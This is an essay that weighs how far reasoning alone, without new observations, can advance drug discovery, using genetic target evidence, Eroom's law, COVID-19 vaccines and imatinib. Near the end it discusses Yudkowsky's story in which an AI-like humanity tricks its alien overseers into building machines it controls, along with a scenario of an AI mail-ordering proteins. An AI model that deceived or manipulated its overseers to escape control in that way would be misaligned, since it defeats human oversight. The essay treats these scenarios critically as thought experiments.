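Human genetics offers evidence about a target before anyone has made a drug against it. Each parent passes on one of their two copies of a gene at random. People who inherit a version that makes less of a protein, or a weaker form of it, are therefore much like people randomly assigned to take a drug against that protein for life. If they get a disease less often than other people, a drug that blocks the protein may prevent that disease.

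PCSK9 is the standard example of a drug target supported by human genetics. This protein makes the liver destroy the receptors that remove LDL cholesterol from the blood. In 2003, a French group linked its gene to inherited high cholesterol (liangchang, *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology*). In 2005, Helen Hobbs and Jonathan Cohen found people with variants that disabled the gene. These people had 88% less coronary heart disease over 15 years. Drug companies therefore had good evidence that blocking PCSK9 would protect the heart and that people could live with little of the protein. Pfizer had no such evidence about HDL when it tested torcetrapib.

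The experiment is imperfect because a genetic variant acts from before birth, whereas a patient may start a drug after decades of damage. A protein can therefore help cause a disease and still be useless as a target once the disease is established.

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, measured how much this kind of evidence is worth. From a commercial database they took drug programs added since 2000 and reduced them to 29,476 pairs, each made up of a target and a disease. They then collected 81,939 links between genes and diseases or other traits. They counted a pair as genetically supported if researchers had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one, which was true of 2,166 pairs, or 7.3%. For each phase they calculated:

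relative success = share of supported pairs that advanced ÷ share of unsupported pairs that advanced

Multiplying the results for the three phases made supported candidates 2.6 times as likely to win approval as unsupported ones. If 7% of unsupported candidates win approval, about 18% of supported ones do, so more than four in five still fail.

Genetic support made the most difference in phases II and III and the least in phase I. That fits the theory, since the variants mainly indicate whether a drug will work, and phase I mostly tests whether people can tolerate it. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* finds that trials that stopped early were less likely to have genetic support (odds ratio 0.73).

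The advantage depends on how sure researchers are that they have the right gene. It was largest, at 3.7, for Mendelian diseases, in which a fault in a single gene causes the illness. Evidence on common diseases comes mostly from genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of large numbers of people with and without a disease. These studies often flag a stretch of DNA between genes, so researchers must infer which nearby gene is responsible. When Minikel and colleagues required more confidence in that inference, the advantage grew. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) likewise found that the likelihood of approval more than doubled when the causal gene was clear.

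*Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies* shows the same gradient. Targets were 2.84 times as likely to reach approval when the evidence was a probably harmful change in the protein itself, and 1.57 times as likely when it was a disease-linked variant that also seemed to alter molecular measurements such as a gene's activity.

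The size of a variant's effect on the disease made no clear difference to whether drugs succeeded. For example, common variants in HMGCR, the gene for the protein that statins block, have small effects, yet the protein is an excellent drug target. A variant may change a protein's activity only slightly, while a drug can block most of it.

These studies are mostly retrospective. Researchers found most of the genetic support after the drug programs had begun, so the successes weren't simply due to companies trying harder with genetically supported drugs. But this also means that few companies had used genetic evidence to choose their targets. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, a review of methods for drawing causal conclusions from genetic variants, warns that the benefit of doing so remains unclear. King and colleagues found that the link with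 genetic support held for later successes when the evidence came from Mendelian diseases.

Type 2 diabetes shows why a ratio of 2.6 can mislead someone choosing a new target. Minikel and colleagues counted 19 genes behind single-gene forms of diabetes, and 4 of them (21%) were already targets of marketed drugs. Of 217 genes known before 2020 only from genome-wide studies, one was a target. Genetic support makes a drug in trials more likely to succeed, but most of these genes will probably never lead to a drug, for example because chemists can't make a suitable molecule or because the patient needs more of the protein rather than less.

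Genetics has barely changed the industry's average so far. Only 4.8% of pairs in active trials had genetic support, compared with 4.2% of those that companies had abandoned. If 7% of all candidates had support and succeeded 18% of the time, while the rest succeeded 7% of the time, the overall rate would be only 7.8%. Part of the reason is that drug programs that started from a genetic finding took an average of 13 years to reach a first trial and 21 years to reach approval.

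Recognizing that inheritance works like a randomized trial was clever, but using that idea required data that no one could have deduced. Regeneron, an American drug company, sequenced the protein-coding DNA of about 640,000 people to find protective variants in GPR75, a gene linked to body weight. About 4 in 10,000 people had them, or roughly 250 in the study, and their odds of obesity were 54% lower. liangchang argues that nobody could find such a target by reasoning harder about the existing literature, and for GPR75 that seems right.

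The case for reasoning is stronger once the data exist. Minikel and colleagues estimate that companies have taken only 1.1% of genetically supported target-disease pairs into human trials. Even for targets that already had a drug in trials and at least one supported disease, companies had put about 17 times as much effort into unsupported diseases as into supported ones. A better planner could probably choose more wisely from the existing evidence, though many of the untried pairs are surely untried for good reasons.

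### Eroom's law

The three successes are part of a longer history in which drug research became far less productive. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, which is equivalent to halving every nine years. Scannell and colleagues named the trend Eroom's law in 2012, spelling "Moore" backward because Moore's law describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

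Over the same period, scientists learned to read DNA, determine the shapes of proteins with X-rays, design molecules on computers and test huge collections of compounds by machine. Some of these methods became thousands of times cheaper. Anyone who expects better tools and more knowledge to produce more drugs has to explain why the opposite happened.

Most of the hundredfold decline in new drugs per dollar must come from companies spending much more on each candidate they test, not from rising failure rates. The share of candidates that succeeded differed only a little more than twofold between the best and worst decades in Filipova and colleagues' averages.

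Scannell's main explanation for the decline is that new drugs have to compete with very good old ones. When a drug's patent expires, it becomes much cheaper and works just as well. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%. A new blood-pressure pill would have to beat several excellent, cheap pills, so companies move to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where decades of research have had less success. The stock of cheap, effective drugs only grows, which explains why the decline has been so steady.

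A simpler theory is that the industry has used up its opportunities. Scannell finds little sign that it is running out of molecules, since the number of possible ones is practically unlimited, or of targets, since many have never been tried. The theory is more convincing for diseases, because the ones that were easy to treat now have treatments.

Researchers also gave up a method that Scannell thinks may have been extremely productive. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors tried new compounds on patients with a freedom that would horrify people today. If so, scientists who knew much less biology did better partly because they could quickly find out what a drug did in people, which would support the view that observations matter most. But they also worked on easier diseases, and we can't rerun that period under modern rules to separate the two effects.

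Laboratory and animal tests may also have become worse at predicting which drugs will work in people. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure predicted this well, so companies used them to find good drugs. Those drugs became cheap generics, and the tests lost their commercial value. The industry was left with diseases for which its tests predict poorly, and testing more molecules faster does not make up for a poor test.

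Companies have a weak incentive to develop better disease models. They can patent a new molecule, but if a better model reveals a new mechanism and early trials confirm it, competitors can use the discovery without having paid for the model. Scannell notes that about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials as of 2018, based on laboratory and animal models that nearly everyone involved considers inadequate. They already know that they need better measurements, so greater intelligence wouldn't solve the problem unless they could also get those measurements more cheaply.

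Which explanation is right matters a great deal for the dispute about intelligence. If diseases have become harder to treat, a real gain in skill might not show up in the failure rate. But if poor tests are the problem, the new tools mostly sped up chemistry, which wasn't holding drugs back.

The decline stopped around 2010. American approvals had run at 20–30 a year and have since roughly doubled. Scannell attributes part of this to genetics, which helps researchers find patients who share the same underlying fault and build better models of their disease. But many of the new drugs are for rare diseases, so each has fewer potential patients. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases in which no single gene plays a large part.

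*The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) analyzed the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that a new drug costs over $3.5 billion and concludes that a lasting recovery "remains elusive", mainly because so many drugs still fail in late-stage trials.

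## When does a new medicine work at the first attempt?

Some medicines work the first time people receive them, and the COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known recent example. Vaccines prevent disease instead of treating it, but they go through the same three phases of human trials as drugs. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020. Within three days Moderna, an American company that had never brought a product to market, had settled on a design with US government scientists. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on March 16. BioNTech, a German company working with Pfizer, began its first trial in April, and by the end of the year the FDA had authorized both vaccines for emergency use. Wellcome Trust's *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2022) puts the usual time for a vaccine's trials and approval at about ten years.

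Both vaccines contain messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The recipient's cells follow these instructions to make the spike, the surface protein that the virus uses to enter cells. The immune system then produces neutralizing antibodies, which attach to the spike and block infection.

The efficacy of a vaccine is the share of cases it prevents. BioNTech and Pfizer enrolled about 43,500 people and gave half of them a placebo. Eight vaccinated people and 162 people on placebo fell ill, so the efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95%. In Moderna's trial of about 30,400 people, 11 vaccinated people and 185 on placebo fell ill. *Status Report on COVID-19 Vaccines Development* gives that vaccine's efficacy as 94.1%.

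### The work behind the designs

Moderna could start manufacturing as soon as the genome came out because a design for the spike already existed (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020, *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA vaccine design enabled by prototype pathogen preparedness*). The spike changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell, and the most useful antibodies recognize the shape it has before fusion. In 2017, researchers studying MERS, a deadlier disease caused by a related coronavirus, found that they could hold the spike in that shape by replacing two of its amino acids with proline, which is unusually stiff. A 2019 review, *Antibodies and vaccines against Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus*, reports that the stiffened MERS spike led to more potent neutralizing antibodies than the natural one.

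In 2020, scientists made the same two changes to the COVID-19 virus's spike. Most approved COVID-19 vaccines now use them, according to *Proscan*, a paper on protein design. No MERS vaccine has been approved, according to *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine* (2026), so the original MERS work has still not led to a product.

The RNA also built on earlier work. Ordinary RNA made in a laboratory causes strong inflammation, and in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that slightly altering one of its building blocks reduces it. RNA also breaks down quickly in the body, so both companies enclosed it in tiny particles of fat. *mRNA technology as one of the promising platforms for the SARS-CoV-2 vaccine* lists the particles' four usual ingredients: a positively charged fat, cholesterol, a phospholipid and polyethylene glycol. Doctors were already using similar particles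 in patisiran, an RNA drug for a rare nerve disease that the FDA approved in 2018.

Much of the speed came from governments taking on financial risk. The Wellcome Trust found that they took on so much that companies could run steps at the same time that they would normally run one after another. This showed sooner whether a particular vaccine worked, but it couldn't make that vaccine more likely to work.

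### Rivals that failed or stumbled

CureVac, another German company, made an mRNA vaccine with the same stiffened spike, also in particles of fat, but it used unmodified RNA. High doses of unmodified RNA can cause unpleasant reactions, so CureVac gave only 12 micrograms, compared with 30 for BioNTech–Pfizer and 100 for Moderna, according to *A third dose of the unmodified COVID-19 mRNA vaccine CVnCoV*.

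The early results looked good. *Safety and immunogenicity of an mRNA-lipid nanoparticle vaccine candidate against SARS-CoV-2*, the report of the phase I trial, found antibodies against the spike in all 23 volunteers tested at that dose, and neutralizing antibodies in 19. The levels were similar to those in people who had recovered from COVID-19. *Translatability scoring in prospective and retrospective COVID drug development cases* gave the vaccine a good score on a checklist for judging whether early results will carry over to patients. In the large trial, 83 vaccinated people fell ill, compared with 145 on placebo. The efficacy was 48.2% after adjustment for group size and length of follow-up, and CureVac never applied for approval.

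New variants of the virus were spreading by then, so the trial couldn't separate their effect on the shortfall from that of the RNA and its low dose. I suspect the vaccine itself caused much of it. CureVac's second version had the same spike and particles, and still used unmodified RNA. The scientists changed only the stretches of RNA on either side of the spike's instructions, and *Optimization of non-coding regions for a non-modified mRNA COVID-19 vaccine* reports much stronger antibody responses in monkeys. They found the new stretches by screening many candidates.

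Merck tried two COVID-19 vaccines that used a weakened live virus to carry the spike gene. One was based on the measles vaccine and the other on the virus in its successful Ebola vaccine. In January 2021 the company stopped both, because volunteers in phase I had weaker immune responses than people who had recovered from COVID-19. Merck had about as much relevant experience as any company in the world, and probably nothing it could have read or calculated beforehand would have warned it.

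The University of Queensland's failure was more avoidable. Its scientists held the spike in shape with a clamp made from two fragments of an HIV protein. The fragments were harmless, and the vaccine produced the desired antibodies. But volunteers also made antibodies to the clamp, and some then falsely tested positive for HIV. The university and its partner, CSL, abandoned the vaccine in December 2020 because fixing the problem would have meant changing widely used HIV tests. The team had told volunteers that they might react to the clamp, but had not expected a reaction strong enough to interfere with the tests.

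Sanofi and GSK mismeasured the amount of spike protein in their COVID-19 vaccine, so volunteers got less than intended and older people responded poorly. The companies corrected the dose and ran new trials. Airfinity's *COVID-19 vaccines pipeline* (2024) lists their later vaccine, aimed at the Beta variant, among those approved in the US, UK or EU.

### How COVID-19 vaccines did as a group

About one in five COVID-19 vaccines that entered trials reached the market, according to Airfinity. By September 2024 it had counted 76 approved vaccines, 166 still in trials and 107 that were inactive, rejected or discontinued. But 26 of the 76 were working vaccines updated for new variants, so they were hardly first attempts. Without them, the rate is 50 out of 323, or about 15%. Also excluding the vaccines still in trials raises it to 50 out of 157, or 32%.

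Estimates for ordinary vaccines vary even more. *Estimating Probabilities of Success of Vaccine and Other Anti-Infective Therapeutic Development Programs* (Lo, Siah and Wong, 2020) found that vaccines with a commercial sponsor succeeded far more often than those without one. *The State of Innovation in Vaccines and Prophylactic Antibodies for Infectious Diseases* (Thomas and Wessel, 2023) counted only FDA approvals. *Probability of Success and Timelines for the Development of Vaccines* (MacPherson, Hutchinson and colleagues) also looked at FDA approvals, but only for emerging viral diseases such as Ebola and Zika.

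| Who counted | Vaccines | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfinity, without updates | COVID-19 | Approval in any country | 15%, or 32% of those with a known outcome |
| Wellcome Trust | Vaccines before COVID-19 | Market authorization | About 16% |
| Lo and colleagues | Infectious diseases, 2000–2020 | Approval in any country | 39.6% with a commercial sponsor, 6.8% without |
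| Thomas and Wessel | Infectious diseases, 2013–2022 | FDA approval | 11% |
| MacPherson and colleagues | Emerging viruses, 2005–2020 | FDA approval within 12 years of phase I | 7.1% |

Lo and colleagues also leave out programs still under way, so their 39.6% is best compared with the 32%. By that comparison, COVID-19 vaccines did no better than ordinary commercial ones. They were developed much faster, but most still failed or stalled.

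The group rate is only a rough measure of how often the science worked. It can understate success because some developers stopped after others had succeeded. Sanofi dropped a separate mRNA vaccine once the BioNTech–Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were widely available, according to *SARS-CoV-2*, a review of the candidates. The rate can also overstate success, because approval in any one country can be a low standard. The 18 products on Airfinity's list for the US, UK and EU came from only six developers or partnerships.

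In *Data-Driven Vaccine Clinical Trial Design Features and Associated Progress Patterns*, Chan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted individual trials instead of vaccines. They found that 49.2% of COVID-19 trials led to the next phase or to authorization, compared with 35.8% of all vaccine trials.

### Imatinib

Imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukemia, is the standard example of a cancer drug that worked almost at once. In this cancer, the bone marrow makes too many white blood cells. Nearly every patient has the same genetic fault: two chromosomes have swapped pieces, fusing parts of two genes, BCR and ABL. The fused gene produces an enzyme that is always switched on. *Four Decades of Molecular Innovation in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia* describes this enzyme's activity as necessary and sufficient to drive the disease.

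The first trial of imatinib began in 1998. Of the 54 patients who took at least 300 milligrams a day after an older treatment had failed, 53 returned to normal blood counts, usually within a month. The FDA approved the drug in May 2001, before researchers had reported the results of its phase III trial.

Much work came before that trial. The BCR-ABL enzyme is a kinase, one of a large family of enzymes that control other proteins by attaching phosphate to them. *Kinase-targeted cancer therapies* dates the search for kinase inhibitors against cancer to the mid-1970s. Early inhibitors included sulfur-containing compounds and relatives of staurosporine, a natural substance that blocks many kinases. In 1991, scientists worked out the structure of one kinase and saw that the pocket where it binds ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate, was much the same across the family. Many concluded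 that a drug could never block one kinase without blocking the others.

That argument was sensible and based on good data, but it was wrong. Chemists at the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, later part of Novartis, had found a promising molecule among thousands they were screening against a different kinase. They then made and assessed hundreds of new compounds, according to *From fatal disease to functional cure*. Structural studies showed only later that imatinib is selective because it binds to ABL in an inactive shape that few other kinases share. In the interview *Paul Workman*, the cancer researcher calls the delay between understanding cancer genes and having drugs like imatinib a "frustrating 20-year gap".

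### Why these succeeded

Researchers knew the cause of both diseases, a virus for COVID-19 and a single faulty enzyme for the leukemia. Their knowledge was less complete for gefitinib, a lung cancer drug that also blocks a kinase. The drug reached patients soon after imatinib but helped only some of them. In 2004, researchers discovered that the patients who responded had tumors with mutations that switched the kinase on.

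But knowing what causes a disease isn't enough. Scientists have known for about forty years that HIV causes AIDS, yet MacPherson and colleagues counted 60 HIV vaccine candidates in trials and no approvals. COVID-19 differs in an important way, because most people recover from it while almost nobody clears HIV. Recovery showed that the immune system could defeat the coronavirus, so a vaccine only had to prompt the same defense earlier. Gene variants that protect people from a disease give similar evidence about drug targets.

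Researchers also had an early sign that the treatment was working. For imatinib, it was the white blood cell count, which is almost a direct measure of the disease. For the vaccines, it was neutralizing antibodies. *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines* reports that high levels of these antibodies were associated with protection in animals vaccinated against SARS and MERS. An early sign is useful only if it is part of how the treatment helps. Torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol as planned, yet it harmed patients. Even a good sign can mislead when nobody knows how much of it is enough, as happened in CureVac's trial.

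The effects were also large enough for the vaccines to succeed despite many imperfect choices. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccination in children and adolescents with and without type 1 diabetes* gives an efficacy of 70.4% for AstraZeneca's vaccine, 66% for Johnson & Johnson's and 89.3% for Novavax's, none of which uses mRNA. CoronaVac, from the Chinese company Sinovac, uses killed virus, a method that dates from the nineteenth century, and its trials gave results between 50.6% and 91.2%. Since so many different methods worked, success didn't require a brilliant planner. The trials were still too small to reveal everything, and doctors recognized that the mRNA vaccines occasionally cause heart inflammation only after millions of people had received them.

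Such conditions are easy to pick out after the fact, and they don't guarantee success. Moderna's vaccine against cytomegalovirus, a common virus that can harm babies before birth, failed in phase III in 2025, even though it targeted a known cause, used the same RNA technology and produced good antibody results.

### Were they really first attempts?

If a first attempt begins when people first take a particular molecule, the vaccines and imatinib both succeeded at the first attempt. The case for imatinib is stronger, because almost no one had tested a selective kinase inhibitor in cancer patients before, whereas several companies had already given people mRNA vaccines against other diseases.

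But the companies still learned from their early trials. Moderna tried three doses in phase I. At the highest, 250 micrograms, 21% of volunteers had severe reactions after the second injection, according to *mRNA vaccines*. The company used 100 micrograms in phase III. BioNTech put four candidates into early trials and chose the one that combined a good immune response with milder side effects in older people, so its success was the best of four attempts.

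The world as a whole made far more attempts than that. By October 2020, according to MacPherson and colleagues, 30 candidates had reached phase II or III. They estimate that a vaccine against an emerging virus other than influenza has only a 3.2% chance of getting from phase II to FDA approval within ten years. If 30 such vaccines succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

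1 − 0.968³⁰ ≈ 62%

The candidates weren't independent, since nearly all of them used the spike protein, but the calculation shows how a field can be likely to succeed even when each developer is likely to fail. The number of attempts doesn't explain why two of the earliest candidates both reached about 95% efficacy, though. Their designers had much better information than the usual developer of a vaccine for a new virus.

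The choice of spike is the best evidence here for the power of reasoning. Scientists took a change that worked in MERS, predicted that it would work in a virus they had known for days, and were right. They could make that prediction because other people had spent years studying how coronavirus spikes behave. When the first SARS virus appeared in 2003, researchers also had its genome within weeks, but they took about 20 months to give a vaccine to the first volunteer, partly because the epidemic had ended and the work was no longer urgent. The scientists of 2003 were presumably no less intelligent than those of 2020, but they had no stabilized spike to copy and no mRNA vaccine ready to carry it.

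## How far can reasoning go without new observations?

The designers of the COVID-19 vaccines drew on years of earlier measurements. Information theory, the mathematics of evidence and messages, limits how much anyone can learn from such measurements by thinking about them.

### The information ceiling

Let Y be the outcome someone wants to predict, such as whether a drug will help patients, and let X be all the evidence available beforehand. The mutual information, I(X;Y), is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y on average. Thinking turns X into something else, such as a score or a recommendation, written f(X). A basic theorem called the data processing inequality then applies:

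I(f(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

An analysis can't contain more information about the outcome than the evidence it started from. If two drugs look the same in every measurement anyone has made, even a genius can do no better than chance at choosing between them.

The limit is looser than it looks, because X has to include everything the reasoner knows, from chemistry to the results of old trials, and facts that seem useless alone may be informative together. The theorem also ignores how much computation reasoning takes. A message encrypted with a public key can be fully determined by the scrambled text and the key, yet ordinary computers would take far too long to recover it. Someone who found a faster method could read the message without any new data. Intelligence can therefore bring a reasoner closer to the limit, but only new data can raise it. The dispute is largely about how far below the limit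 people are now.

Bayes' rule shows how strong evidence about a drug has to be:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence turns up with drugs that work than with drugs that don't. A drug with a 10% chance of success has odds of 1 to 9, so raising that chance to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates would work, and 90% of the working drugs pass a test but only 10% of the others do. Nine working drugs pass, and so do nine of the 90 others, so a drug that passes has a 50% chance of working.

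Getting from 50% to 90% requires multiplying the odds by another factor of nine. A second test of the same quality would do this, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. Reanalyzing the first test's results with better software doesn't count as a second test.

Evidence this strong is rare. The genetic support that Minikel and colleagues measured has a likelihood ratio of roughly three to one, which would raise a 10% chance of success to 25%.

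### Better tests or more candidates

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a mathematical model of how companies search for drugs. Each candidate has a score R for how well it would ultimately do, usually with the regulator, and a score Y on whatever test the company uses to choose. Y could come from a binding measurement, an animal experiment or an experienced chemist's hunch. The test's predictive validity is the correlation between Y and R, written ρ. A test with a ρ of 1 ranks the candidates perfectly, and a test with a ρ of 0 is useless.

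The company takes forward only the candidates that score above a threshold on Y. If it screens more candidates, it can set a higher threshold and keep one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000. But a higher threshold helps only to the extent that the test is accurate. Over much of the range that Scannell and Bosley tried, raising ρ by 0.1 improved the success rate more than screening ten times as many candidates.

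In a simplified model where both scores follow a bell curve, a candidate's expected true quality is ρ times its test score. The top scorer among 1,000 candidates is about 3.24 standard deviations above the average test score, and the top scorer among 10,000 is about 3.85 above.

| Predictive validity (ρ) | Candidates screened | Expected true quality of the top scorer, in standard deviations above average |
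|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 1.30 |
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.62 |

Using several mediocre tests is also a poor substitute for using one good one. In one of Scannell and Bosley's comparisons, a company using a single test with a ρ of 0.9 had to screen 14 candidates for each good one. With three tests in a row, each with a ρ of 0.6, it had to screen 70. Adding a second test could even lower the success rate if its results mostly matched the first test's and it predicted the outcome poorly.

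All this comes from a simulation. Nobody knows the real value of ρ for most tests, because a company can't give thousands of candidates to patients to find out which tests were right. The general lesson is still convincing, and it gives reason to doubt that faster computers will produce many more drugs just by screening more candidates. *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) reports that public databases already list more than a million molecules with known biological activity, while only thousands of drugs have reached the market.

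But a hunch counts as a test in this model, so an AI's prediction does too. A better reasoner could raise ρ as far as the information ceiling by combining old measurements more skillfully. Scannell and Bosley suspect that experienced scientists often have a good sense of which tests to trust, but give it too little weight compared with speed, cost and fashion. If so, some improvement is possible without new data.

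### Arguments that thinking isn't enough

The writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, he argues that no intelligence could figure out how the human body works by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because many of the necessary experiments have not yet been done. Those experiments take calendar time, since no one can hurry a cell's metabolism. Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science and ask questions that no human would.

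A later post, The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, adds that problems require imagination and perseverance, which people can supply. This argument is weaker because an AI might well be imaginative and persistent too. It would still lack any measurement that nobody had made.

Kelly was answering a scenario in which a new AI solves protein folding within hours and orders working proteins by mail, much like the one in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. Part of that scenario has since come true, though not in hours. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of proteins accurately from their sequences, which scientists had been trying to do for 50 years. It learned from structures and sequences that scientists had already collected, so that data contained much more than people had extracted from it.

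Daphne Koller, a machine-learning researcher who founded the drug company insitro, thinks AlphaFold is a poor guide to the rest of drug discovery. Her 2026 essay *Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands* argues against the assumption that we already understand human biology well enough for a clever AI to find cures from what we know. As Shaywitz recounts, Koller divides drug discovery into finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and matching the drug to patients. AI has made most of its visible progress in making drugs, but Koller argues that these drugs often act on the wrong mechanism.

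Deep Phenotype, insitro's newsletter, explains why protein folding was unusually favorable for prediction. A protein's shape depends much more on physics than on species, so structures from bacteria help predict human ones. Findings about disease carry over between species much less well. Mice don't normally develop the amyloid deposits of Alzheimer's disease, partly because their version of the amyloid protein differs from ours at three positions. The two most widely used mouse models of the disease reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes found in patients. Researchers also haven't measured how most types of human cell respond to most genetic changes.

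Koller also argues that AI improves quickly when it gets quick, cheap feedback, as a programmer does by running code. Drug developers have to wait to see how patients respond. Deep Phenotype estimates that a drug takes about 108 months to get from the choice of a candidate to the market, and that doctors spend about 54 of those months treating and observing patients. It projects that AI will remove only 11–17% of the total time.

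Koller has a commercial interest in this argument, since insitro's business depends on collecting human biological data. But the history of CETP fits it well. Chemists at four companies made molecules that blocked the protein, but raising HDL was still the wrong idea. Koller thinks a good model of the biology behind one disease can be enough to make a drug for it, even without a complete model of the body.

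A different argument is that some things are unpredictable however much anyone measures. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) base this argument on chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every day, they grow about a thousandfold in ten days, so measurements a thousand times as precise would extend a forecast by only ten days. Weather forecasts become useless after about ten days, and Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behavior unpredictable too.

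They also accept that many chaotic systems have predictable averages. Nobody can forecast the weather on a given day next July, but July in Chicago will be warmer than January. Drug trials also measure averages. A company has to predict whether fewer patients will have heart attacks, not which patients will, and those averages are stable enough for approved drugs to keep working. Chaos therefore probably explains little of drug failure. A LessWrong commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* adds that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable.

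### Yudkowsky's alien message

Yudkowsky agrees that the ceiling exists but argues that people are nowhere near it. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, humans represent an AI and aliens represent us. The average person on Earth has an IQ of 140, and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern that carries about four million bits over a month and a half. Scientists work out that the pattern is probably a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and later messages help them infer the physics of that space. Eventually they understand the aliens sending the messages, who are not very intelligent, and trick one into mixing some vials, which produces tiny machines that humans control. This takes humanity half a billion years, but the aliens experience it as three days.

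Yudkowsky's most disputed claim is that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He compares reasoners with Solomonoff induction, an ideal procedure that no real computer could carry out. It considers every explanation a computer could express, gives more weight to the simpler ones and updates all the weights with each new bit of data. By that standard, even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently.

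A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the apple video contains almost nothing about gravity as Newton or Einstein understood it. Two falling apples don't visibly move toward each other, because the attraction between them is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. To explain the fall by masses attracting each other, the AI would have to suppose an enormous unseen object below the picture, when simpler explanations fit just as well. More frames would add little, because the 2,001st shows much the same as the first 2,000. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in the 18th century, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

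titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would consider the right theory likely, which is a stronger claim than merely having it on a list. The weaker claim may well be true, but it is much less useful to a planner. In 2006, anybody at Pfizer could have listed the possibility that HDL was only a marker of good health. The company still had to decide whether to bet on torcetrapib, and a list of possibilities doesn't say which one to bet on.

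The events of Yudkowsky's story also support pure thought less than its moral does. The best minds on Earth study the first message for ten years and are left with two leading theories. The second message rules one of them out, and the third forces a major revision of the physics. The humans also read the aliens' research papers before they attempt the trick with the vials. The trick works the first time, but only because Yudkowsky decided it would, and the dispute is about whether such a plan would work.

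### Diminishing returns and better experiments

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a position in between in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks how much a little more intelligence helps when everything else stays the same, which economists would call the marginal return to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, he argues, more intelligence helps less and less when progress is limited by a lack of data, the time experiments take, unpredictability, the need for other people's permission, or the laws of physics. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them, so being much smarter might help them mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

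Kording's *Intelligence saturation* gives an economic version of the argument. If physical capacity stays fixed, the gains from adding intelligence level off, and developing new cures requires trials in people as well as reading. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in Asia Times, calls intelligence a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, where each improvement changes the ball less as it approaches a perfect sphere. Yudkowsky also believes there is a limit, but thinks we are immensely far from it.

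None of these arguments rules out an AI making its own observations. Amodei thinks a powerful AI would do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments, directing robots or people to run them, and inventing new ways to measure, and that people are wrong to imagine AI as a tool for analyzing data. Choosing experiments well can greatly reduce the number needed. If a disease has 1,000 possible causes and only one is real, a researcher who tests them one at a time will need about 500 experiments on average, while one who can rule out half of the remaining causes with each experiment will need about ten. This is consistent with the information ceiling, since each yes-or-no result still provides at most one bit.

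Biology rarely offers experiments that divide the possibilities so neatly. The most informative experiment, giving the drug to patients, is also the slowest. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) describes laboratories in which AI and robots have cut a cycle of designing, making and testing from months to days. But these laboratories work mostly with molecules and cells, and a good result there may not carry over to patients. Szalay, in *AI in drug discovery*, a 2023 OECD essay, expects AI to help mainly by choosing the experiments most likely to succeed, and doesn't expect it to eliminate clinical trials.

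Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make biology's most important discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. His evidence is that a small number of researchers make many of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck, and that people could have made some of them much earlier. His main example is CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. He writes that it had been known since the 1980s, but that people took another 25 years to see how to use it.

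CRISPR is a weaker example than it sounds, because much of the 25 years between its discovery and the gene-editing tool went into finding out what it was. In 1987, Japanese scientists reported odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA but didn't know what they were for. Researchers proposed in 2005 that the sequences were part of a defense against viruses, and an experiment confirmed it in 2007. The editing tool followed in 2012. Still, the 2005 proposal came largely from comparing the sequences with viral DNA in existing databases, so reasoning about old data did contribute.

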